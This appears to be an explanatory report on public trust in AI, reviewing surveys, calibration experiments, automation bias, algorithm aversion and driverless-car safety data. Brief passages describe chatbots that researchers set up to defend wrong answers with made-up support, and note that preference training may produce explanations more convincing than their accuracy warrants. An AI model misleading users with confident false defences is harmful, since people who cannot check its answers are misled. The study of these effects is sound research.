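*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports how 3,488 US adults felt about AI when Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, surveyed them from 22 to 28 June 2026. In Britain, the government's technology department (DSIT, 2026) published official statistics from 30,698 people aged 16 or over, whom it contacted by writing to randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026.

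*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey and also the oldest. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, who responded online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped pay for it.

| Where and when | What people answered | Result |
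|---|---|---|
| United States, June 2026 | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
| United Kingdom, 2025–26 | Which risks they see in the use of AI, from a list | 74% chose that information may not be accurate |
| United Kingdom, 2025–26 | Whether they had used generative AI in the last three months | 59% had |
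| 47 countries, 2024–25 | "How willing are you to trust AI?", with a use of AI named | 46% willing, 19% neither, 35% unwilling |
| 47 countries, 2024–25 | How often they "intentionally use AI tools" | 66% at least every few months |
| 47 countries, 2024–25, employees who use AI at work | How often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" | 34% never, 24% rarely, 42% sometimes or more often |

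Only one of these questions is about trust. Pew's question is about the spread of AI, which people can dislike for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

The 74% in Britain are right that AI systems give inaccurate information. One of them may check every answer, while another may think errors are too rare to make checking worthwhile. Among online respondents who had not used generative AI recently, preferring to do things without it was a more common reason for not using it (44%) than worrying about accuracy (31%).

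The 46% figure for willingness to trust AI combines answers about different subjects. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of four: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Willingness ranged from 42% for hiring and promotion to 52% for healthcare, with generative AI at 44%. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, either by relying on a system's output or by giving it information, so someone who believes a chatbot's answers but would never show it her bank statements could reasonably say she is unwilling to trust it.

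Of the same respondents, 65% agreed that AI systems are technically able, for example that they give accurate output, while 52% agreed that they are safe and ethical to use. So a low trust score partly reflects concerns about privacy, security and harm to other people. A campaign that convinced everyone of AI's accuracy would not address those concerns.

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, compares what US adults and AI experts expect from AI over the next 20 years. For medical care, 84% of the experts and 44% of the public expected a positive effect. For schools, the figures were 61% and 24%. This gap does not show that the public trusts AI too little, because a forecast about society in the 2040s does not measure how often a system is right today. It may also be the experts who are wrong, particularly if their careers give them reasons for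 optimism.

### How people can distrust AI and still not check it

Gillespie and colleagues report two figures of 66% that are easy to confuse: 66% of all respondents use AI at least every few months, and 66% of employees who use AI at work had ever relied on its output without evaluating it. The second figure, which they summarize as two in three employees, doesn't show a habit, because more than a third of those people said they did it rarely. The 42% who did it at least sometimes are better evidence of regular unchecked use. Among students who use AI in their studies, 49% did so at least sometimes.

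About half of employees (53%) said they were willing to trust AI for work. Employees who use AI tend to trust it more than those who don't, so the employees who distrust AI may not be the ones who use it carelessly. In Britain, 74% of all adults see inaccuracy as a risk and 59% use generative AI, so at least 33% must both see the risk and use the technology.

The overlap extends to medical questions. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found in the same Pew survey that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health-related reason. Use was much higher among people more excited than concerned about AI (60%) than among people more concerned than excited (21%). But the concerned group is much larger, at 52% of adults, so about 11% of all US adults are mainly worried about AI and still use chatbots for health, which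 is nearly a third of everyone who does so.

Convenience is one reason people use AI even when they doubt its answers. In that survey, 28% of adults said they used chatbots to get health information quickly, and 22% because chatbots are cheap or free. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer may still prefer it to waiting three weeks for an appointment. In the Melbourne survey, 48% of employees feared being left behind if they didn't use AI, and employees under more strain reported more careless use.

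People may also be thinking of different things when they answer a survey about AI and when they use it. A question about trusting AI may bring to mind software that rejects job applicants, while the output they accept without checking may be a suggested subject line for an email, where an error does almost no harm. Neville Moray argued that it makes sense for machine operators to check a system less often if it seldom fails or if its failures do little harm, and his argument applies here too. Relying on AI without checking it is a sign of over-trust only when the stakes or the error rate justified a check.

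Employees' own reports suggest that some of them trusted AI too much. Of those who use AI, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it, though only 31% said this had happened more than rarely.

User satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether people trust AI too little or too much. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% call it somewhat helpful. Someone who received a wrong diagnosis with a clear, reassuring explanation would probably have called the information helpful too.

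### Why an attitude survey can't show a mismatch

A poll alone cannot show whether people trust an AI system too little or too much, because that also depends on how often the system is right, which has to be tested. Suppose 46 of 100 people polled say they would trust a chatbot's advice on tenancy law. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time and most tenants know little law, many of the other 54 would do better to listen to it, but if it is right only half the time, the 46 trust it too much.

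Even with test results, a pollster would struggle to compare people's trust with the AI's reliability, because nobody knows what accuracy corresponds to being "somewhat willing" to trust something. It might mean 60% to one respondent and 95% to another. For a more useful survey, pollsters would name the product and the kind of question, ask people how many of ten answers they expect to be right, and then count how many are.

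Trends in trust have the same problem. Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of their countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Over the next two years, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. The researchers suggest that experiencing errors prompted a "healthy recalibration". That is plausible, since people who have seen a chatbot invent a reference have learned that it can be unreliable.

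But the systems were changing as well. If AI became more reliable over those two years while trust in it fell, some people may have gone from trusting it too much to trusting it too little. Without a measure of accuracy in both years, the drop from 52% to 43% could mean either that trust came closer to matching AI's reliability or that it fell too low. The two surveys also had different respondents, so they can't show whether the people who lost trust were the ones who had seen mistakes.

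### An experiment with known answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both trust and reliability. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with an answer and explanation from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

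Some participants judged answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 had given to multiple-choice questions on ten subjects, including high-school physics and world history. Others judged short trivia answers from a small version of GPT-4o. Few participants knew the multiple-choice material, so they had to judge mostly by the explanation. Chatbot users are often in the same position, because they ask about things they don't know.

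The researchers compared participants' confidence with the language model's own confidence, which users normally don't see. On multiple-choice questions, the model assigns a probability to each option, and the researchers used the probability of the option it picked. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Saying that a model "knows" how likely it is to be right refers to these probabilities.

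They then scored people and models on calibration and discrimination. For calibration, they sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

If someone gives 30 answers with 90% confidence and gets 18 right, and gives 10 answers with 60% confidence and gets 6 right, the error is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0, or 0.225. The score used for discrimination was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

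The models' own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on trivia. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60, meaning they were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one only about 6 times in 10.

Participants were also much worse calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Their calibration error for GPT-3.5 was about 0.29, and it was no smaller among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject. In the Melbourne survey, 55% of respondents said they could evaluate the accuracy of AI responses. Many of them are probably mistaken, at least about unfamiliar subjects.

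The experiment is weaker evidence that people over-trust chatbots in everyday life. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, including many where confidence was low, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who had correctly learned that a chatbot usually answers ordinary questions well would have looked overconfident on this set. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Mixing high-confidence and low-confidence answers should have made that easier.

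When people are this poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, judging each answer can score worse than accepting or ignoring them all. Suppose again that an AI is right 80% of the time and a user gets 60% of questions right alone. If the user accepts 69% of the AI's right answers and 51% of its wrong ones, which is about what an AUC of 0.59 allows, the user scores 76 out of 100. Accepting every answer would score 80. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, the same user scores about 53, but would score 60 by ignoring it. People who judge individual answers this badly would gain more from knowing whether the AI is better than they are at the task. This partly supports the Tony Blair Institute's view that the level of trust matters, provided the AI is the better of the two.

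### Longer explanations and honest hedges

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations in nine styles. The researchers varied the length of the models' explanations and the certainty they expressed ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words.

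People were more confident when the wording was more certain, as one would hope. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra words didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, a difference too small to matter much. A company that wanted only to raise trust could therefore do so by making its chatbot's explanations longer.

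Developers train chatbots partly on which responses people prefer, and people tend to prefer detailed ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this training could unintentionally produce explanations that are more convincing than the accuracy of the answers justifies. They also suggest another possible cause. After giving an answer, a model may simply generate the text most likely to follow it, which is a confident defence of that answer.

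In the second experiment, every question appeared in every style, so style was unrelated to how likely an answer was to be right. To test a correction, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this selection, people's calibration and discrimination both moved closer to the model's, for all three models.

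This was a simulation, and nobody used a chatbot that hedged honestly throughout. The effect might be larger in real use, because people could learn that the hedges are informative. It might also fade if people stopped noticing them.

Judging the model's answers better did not help participants give better answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave their own answer after seeing the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't change this, because people who recognised a doubtful answer had no better answer to replace it with. Outside a laboratory, they might have rung a pharmacist or looked at an official website, and a warning about a doubtful answer is much more useful to people who can do that.

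Honest hedging would also have limits, because a model's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether its answer is correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, a 2026 paper on why models state falsehoods, puts the AUC of that confidence between 0.70 and 0.85 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on realistic factual questions.

 

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that a model that doesn't answer when unsure would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. If it could answer 75 out of 100 questions correctly, it would withhold at least 38 of those answers. Many users would find that maddening, and developers have mostly chosen to let their models answer.

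### Comparing one chatbot with another

A chatbot that often declines to answer instead of guessing may seem more trustworthy than one that always answers, even if it is no more accurate. A model's guessing rate is the number of questions it answers wrongly as a share of all those it either answers wrongly or declines to answer.

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it doesn't know the right one. A rate of 60% therefore does not mean that 60% of the model's answers are wrong. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 4 has a rate of 60%, because it answered wrongly on 6 of the 10 it didn't know. But only 6 of the 96 answers it gave are wrong, or about 6%. A model that answers 40 correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 54 has a rate of 10%, yet 6 of its 46 answers are wrong, or 13%. To decide how far to trust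 an answer, a user would also need to know how often the model knows the right one.

An AI system's accuracy on one task also does not reliably predict its accuracy on another. Skin-cancer classifiers do better on some sets of images than on others, and a chatbot that answers general-knowledge questions well may still give a voter last year's registration deadline.

An overall figure for chatbots would also hide differences between products. If one chatbot gets 95% of questions about voting right and another gets 65%, a voter who expects both to be right 80% of the time trusts the first too little and the second too much. A public message that named the products would help her more, as long as it was recent.

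### Trust learned from an older model

The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested are now several generations old. A participant in that study who concluded that chatbots get about half of hard questions right would have been correct about GPT-3.5. If a newer model gets 90% of the same questions right and that person's trust is still 0.5, the gap between trust and accuracy is −0.4. The gap comes from outdated evidence, not faulty reasoning.

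This could lead him to give many more wrong answers on subjects he doesn't know. In earlier research that the study cites, people without specialised knowledge got about 35% of similar questions right. At that rate, he would get about 35 out of 100 right working alone, compared with 90 if he accepted the newer model's answers.

Under-trust of this kind may correct itself more slowly than over-trust. People who rely on a chatbot too much keep using it and will run into some of its mistakes, even if they don't recognise them all, whereas someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 has no new experience to learn from. The British adults who avoid generative AI because it might be inaccurate won't find out first-hand whether it has improved, though some of them may be right that it still isn't good enough for what they need.

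Switching models can also lead people to trust AI too much. Someone used to a chatbot that declines nearly every question it can't answer will reasonably assume that the answers it does give are probably correct. If she switches to one that guesses at more than half of the questions it can't answer, the same assumption will lead her to trust it too much, even if the new chatbot gets more questions right overall.

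## What misplaced trust and misplaced distrust cost

Too much trust in a chatbot leads people to act on its wrong answers, and too little leads them to ignore correct ones. Psychologists have studied the first problem mainly as automation bias. One form of the second is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than the alternative. Which problem does more harm depends mostly on how often the system is wrong.

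### How automation bias works

Automation bias starts with a cue, such as an alarm, a suggested diagnosis or a chatbot's answer. Because the cue is usually right, people look less carefully at everything else. They may then follow a cue that is wrong, as when a driver follows a navigation app down a closed road. Researchers call this an error of commission. They may also miss a problem that the system failed to flag, as when a driver speeds because the app didn't announce a new limit. This is an error of omission.

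*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computerised aid, because people also miss things when no machine is helping them. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were.

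In Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, the aid failed to announce six of 100 events and recommended the wrong response to another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, although they could have caught each error by glancing at the gauges or the map. Only one student followed none of the wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

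These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Yet they still relied on it in the cases where they shouldn't have. Lowering people's opinion of a system may therefore do little to make them check it.

Over all 100 events in the experiment, students with the aid got about 89 right and students without it got about 84. The aided students got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. The claim in the published summary that students without the aid outperformed those with it is true only of the events where the aid failed. If the aid had failed on about 20 events in 100, and students had checked it no more often, the gain and the loss would have cancelled out.

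*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of the experiments up to then, argues that the cause is mainly attention. People monitor a machine poorly while doing other work, because that work competes for their attention and the machine seems to need less of it. Expertise doesn't remove this competition. Knowing exactly what a gauge should read doesn't help a pilot who doesn't look at it, and years of flying with a dependable system give her little reason to look.

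People told to check the machine still have other tasks competing for their attention, so Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instruction alone does not prevent automation bias. A study of two-person crews by Skitka and colleagues suggests a partial exception. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Trained people can check a wrong recommendation, but when an alarm fails to sound, nothing prompts them to check. Working in pairs did not reduce either type of error.

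Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because several mechanisms can produce the same mistake. One person may never look at the contrary evidence, while another looks at it but trusts the machine more. Advice to check the evidence more often would help only the first person.

Most people aren't doing another demanding task, such as flying an aircraft, while they use a chatbot, so divided attention explains less of their behaviour. But Skitka's students had accurate instruments to check against, and many chatbot users have no comparable way to check a chatbot's answers.

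### Doctors who received wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misjudged most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

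*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more recent trial, which used a chatbot. Researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 doctors in the summer of 2025, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. Half the doctors saw the original recommendations, while the rest saw versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

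Doctors who saw no planted errors scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw errors in half their cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The gap on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large, assuming both groups did equally well on the rest. The errors lowered scores even though the doctors were free to ignore the recommendations and had taken a course that taught them to be critical.

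But neither experiment shows how much worse the doctors did with bad advice than they would have done without AI. Both compare good advice with bad advice, and good advice may account for part of the gap by raising scores. To measure the harm, researchers need a group that works without AI.

### Members of the public who received wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven short reasoning problems, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, not ten. About a third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer to some problems and to state the tempting wrong answer confidently on others.

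People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. With the chatbot available, they got 71.0% right when its answer was correct, a gain of about 25 percentage points, and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong, a loss of about 14. They consulted the chatbot on just over half the problems. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. Access to the chatbot also raised their confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

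These figures also imply that people who trusted the chatbot this much would have outscored the group working alone if it had been right more than about 36% of the time, assuming they used it the same way whatever its accuracy. Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender". It may well be bad for people's habits of thought, but it lowered their scores only because the researchers made the chatbot wrong so often.

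*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people who keep using a bad adviser learn to ignore it. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer each time for some participants and the wrong answer each time for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of students in the first three experiments who adopted its answer in the fifth conversation.

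| The fifth question, and whether students learned the right answer after each conversation | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their own answer, learned the right one | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their own answer, did not learn the right one | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, learned the right one | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, did not learn the right one | 38% | 48% |

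A bad record made the chatbot much less persuasive when students learned the right answer after every conversation. When they did not, its record made no reliable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. In the last two rows, the chatbot was always arguing against a correct answer that the student had been almost certain of. It still talked nearly half of the students out of that answer after giving them four wrong answers in a row.

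Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. In the third experiment, students who talked to the chatbot switched to its answer 42% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw only a message naming that answer.

The students noticed some of the chatbot's errors. Across the first two experiments, when it disagreed with them in their first conversation, they adopted its answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. Those who never learned the right answers also thought the always-wrong chatbot made more mistakes than the always-right one. Yet by the fifth conversation they were as likely to follow the always-wrong chatbot as the always-right one. As with Skitka's students, their doubts had little effect on what they did.

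These tests are more severe than ordinary use. A typical chatbot makes mistakes, but its developers haven't told it to defend them by any means available, and it isn't wrong five times out of five. The result that best applies to everyday use is that people who can't check the answers independently can't tell whether a chatbot's record is good or bad, however many questions they ask.

### When people reject a better system

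*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the classic experiments on misplaced distrust, in which people chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. People who had first watched the algorithm make mistakes had less confidence in it than those who had not watched it. They were also less likely to choose it over a less accurate human forecaster, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

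If an algorithm's forecasts are wrong 30 times in 100 and a human's 40 times, anyone who switches to the human after the algorithm's first error will get ten more wrong in every 100. They have noticed a real failure but have not compared it with the human's failures.

Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, lay people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had generally not seen the algorithm make mistakes before deciding how much to rely on it.

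Both patterns seem to appear in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, which gave participants recruited online either a chatbot or a human adviser. Nearly everyone with the chatbot recognised it as AI. It was more persuasive than the human advisers from the first conversation, which looks like appreciation. But among participants whose adviser was right only half the time, and who learned the right answer after each conversation, the chatbot's success rate fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last. The human advisers' rate fell only from 50% to 45%. The same mixed record seems to have reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness more, though it still ended slightly ahead.

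MIT Sloan describes a later meta-analysis of when each reaction appears, covering more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI if they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and that the task did not require treating them as individuals. Forecasting a product's sales is one such task. If either condition failed, they preferred a human. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that both conditions are necessary for people to appreciate AI.

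People are being sensible to some extent, but their judgment depends on whether AI *seems* more capable. Someone who wrongly thinks that software is worse than a doctor at reading scans will reject it for what they take to be a good reason, and will be worse off as a result.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that the aversion is mild on average, with an effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If one random person rated a service from AI and another rated the same service without AI, an effect of this size means that the person rating AI would give the lower score about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no aversion. The size of the effect depended on the kind of task and on what researchers called the AI, and Zehnle and colleagues think much of the aversion is an artefact of how researchers study it.

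Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find this reluctance, known as algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest in highly trained people such as doctors. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. The doctors may have overruled good advice, followed bad advice or both, and the overall results don't show which. They do show that adding a human check to a good system doesn't automatically improve it.

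### Driverless cars

The harm from distrust is easiest to see where a machine replaces a person at a dangerous task. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving injury than comparable human drivers.

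In a survey that the American motoring organisation AAA published in early 2025, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. The survey is older than Waymo's latest figures, and people can be afraid of a ride without thinking it riskier. But if Waymo's figure is right, a passenger in one of its cities who takes a human-driven taxi because she thinks it safer has probably increased the chance of injury for herself and for others on the road. The comparison doesn't cover walking or taking a train.

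The 82% figure is not conclusive, because Waymo produced the analysis itself and the result depends on which human drivers Waymo counts as comparable. Waymo's cars also covered too little distance to show much about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance.

The figure is also an average, and the cars do worse in some situations than others. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips across the country for the second time that year, though it said there had been no injuries or collisions. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls,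 one for a fault it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

Algorithm aversion would lead people to lose more trust after incidents like these than they should. A human driver who drove into roadworks by mistake would not make people doubt human drivers in general. But distrust can also be limited to the conditions in which a system has failed. California stopped the cars on freeways, where they had failed, but let them continue on city streets, where Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week. A passenger who took the same view would accept a ride on city streets but refuse one on the freeway until the company had shown that it had fixed the problem.

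A campaign to raise trust in "self-driving cars" would blur that distinction. More dangerously, it would also blur the one between Waymo's cars and the many private cars that can steer and brake by themselves but need a driver who is ready to take over at any moment. Someone who learned from Waymo's record that cars can now drive themselves, and then stopped watching the road in one of these private cars, would make the same error of omission as Skitka's students.

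### What raising trust would do to each error

A message that made people trust AI more would probably increase errors of commission. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often. When people consulted it, each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer. The study did not change anyone's trust, so these findings are correlational, but they are consistent with Muir and Moray's finding that operators monitored a machine less the more they trusted it. Less monitoring would also mean more errors of omission.

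The same message would reduce the errors people make by ignoring good advice, which can lower accuracy more than the errors they make by following bad advice. An ideal user would accept every right answer from the chatbot and work alone whenever it was wrong. When the chatbot was right, this user would have scored 100%, while Shaw and Nave's participants scored 71%, losing 29 percentage points because they didn't consult it or didn't accept its answer. When it was wrong, the ideal user would have scored about 46%, while the participants scored 31.5%, losing about 14 points because they accepted its answers too readily.

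With a chatbot that is right half the time, those losses come to roughly 14 wrong answers in 100 from using it too little and 7 from following it too much. If it were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, underuse would lead to about 28 wrong answers in 100 and following bad advice to fewer than one. On these numbers, the Tony Blair Institute is right that distrust of a good system wastes most of its benefit. But the participants had reason to hold back, because their chatbot was wrong about half the time.

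A chatbot user can decide whether to trust each answer, but a passenger in a driverless taxi can't accept the car's good decisions and reject its bad ones. She can only choose whether to get in. If the car is safer than the alternative on that route, a message that persuades her to ride reduces her risk, even if she learns nothing about how the car works.

A campaign that raises trust also cannot count on that trust lasting. The people who saw an algorithm outperform a human still turned away from it after seeing it make mistakes.

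### From the laboratory to the public

Experimenters plant far more errors than a good system makes. In the chatbot studies, half or more of the advice was often wrong, because a study with one error in 100 answers would need thousands of participants to measure how people respond to errors. The high error rate makes the total harm look larger than it would be with a good system. It may also make the harm from each error look smaller, because participants who see frequent mistakes have more chances to become wary than users of a system that almost never fails, who have little reason to check its answers.

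The setting matters too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence on doctors and chatbots comes from written cases rather than live consultations. A doctor with a patient in the room can ask another question or order a test. Participants in the puzzle experiments were often told not to look anything up, and a wrong answer did them no harm.

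*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics that found no sign of doctors copying the assessments of a chatbot called PreA into their own notes. A statistical classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who did not, and the two groups did not differ detectably in their diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is some reassurance that doctors at work don't adopt whatever a chatbot produces. But if most of PreA's assessments were sound, a doctor who followed them without thinking would have written much the same notes as one who ignored them. The comparison therefore can't show what those doctors would have done with a bad assessment.

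The students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment learned to distrust a bad adviser because someone told them the right answer within minutes. Outside the laboratory, even people harmed by bad advice may not realize that the advice was at fault. For example, a tenant who loses a deposit after following a chatbot's advice may blame the landlord or the law.

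## What warnings, disclaimers and trust labels do to judgement

People who can't check a chatbot's answer have to judge it by the signs of quality they can see. Companies and regulators supply many of these signs, such as a warning under the chat box about possible mistakes or an outside auditor's seal. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) explains how people use them.

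In the MATCH account, an AI model deserves trust to the extent that it is capable, its developers mean well and it works in a sound way. Users can't observe these qualities directly, so they rely on cues such as an accuracy figure, an explanation, other users' ratings or a polished design. Some users examine the cues closely. Others apply a rule of thumb, such as that an AI must be capable if it can explain itself, or safe if an authority has approved it. People tend to use rules of thumb when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation to look closely.

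Liao and Sundar accept rules of thumb, because nobody can examine everything and some rules work well. They want developers to use "warranted" cues. A cue is warranted if the developer uses it truthfully, it reflects something that makes the model trustworthy, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust. A cue can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. The maker of the imaginary plant app could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but walkers would still misjudge how often its warnings were right.

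The condition of truthfulness is hard to enforce because the maker of a bad system gains as much from looking trustworthy as the maker of a good one. Liao and Sundar borrow from evolutionary theory the idea that a signal is more believable if it is hard to send without having the quality it indicates. Anyone can print "trustworthy AI" on a website, but a firm with a poor product will struggle to pass a strict independent audit. Liao and Sundar therefore want the industry to favour expensive cues, though they acknowledge that small companies may be unable to pay for them.

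Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed that references and helpfulness ratings can raise trust in AI answers even when they provide no evidence that the answers are reliable. They gave 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding references made people trust the answers more, and broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. Some answers also displayed the share of users who had supposedly found them helpful, a figure the researchers had picked at random. People trusted an answer more when this figure was between 65% and 95% than when it was between 5% and 35%.

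### What a general message can change

Most warnings and labels are the same for every answer. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a user finds some answers convincing, some doubtful and some poor.

| How the answer strikes the user | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 50 | 8 |
| Doubtful | 20 | 6 |
| Poor | 10 | 6 |

The user normally accepts both the convincing and the doubtful answers, 70 right and 14 wrong in total. A general warning makes the user stricter, so they accept only the convincing answers, of which 50 are right and 8 are wrong. They avoid 6 wrong answers but lose 20 right ones. No answer moves from one row to another, because the warning contains no information about which answers are wrong. A message that raised trust would have the reverse effect, leading the user to accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

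Researchers can easily mistake this change for better judgement. Before the warning, the user accepted 88% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.25. Afterwards, the user accepted 63% and 40%, and the ratio rose to 1.56, although the user was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It would be stronger evidence of better judgement if people accepted fewer wrong answers without accepting fewer right ones.

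*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which a richer interface led people to follow an AI's advice more often but did not make them better at telling correct advice from wrong. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants followed 68% of its correct advice and 56% of its wrong advice with a plain interface, and 77% and 65% with the richer one. The share of cases in which they followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose from about 62% to 67%, but only because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. If it had been right 25% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the share would have fallen from about 50% to 46%.

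### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

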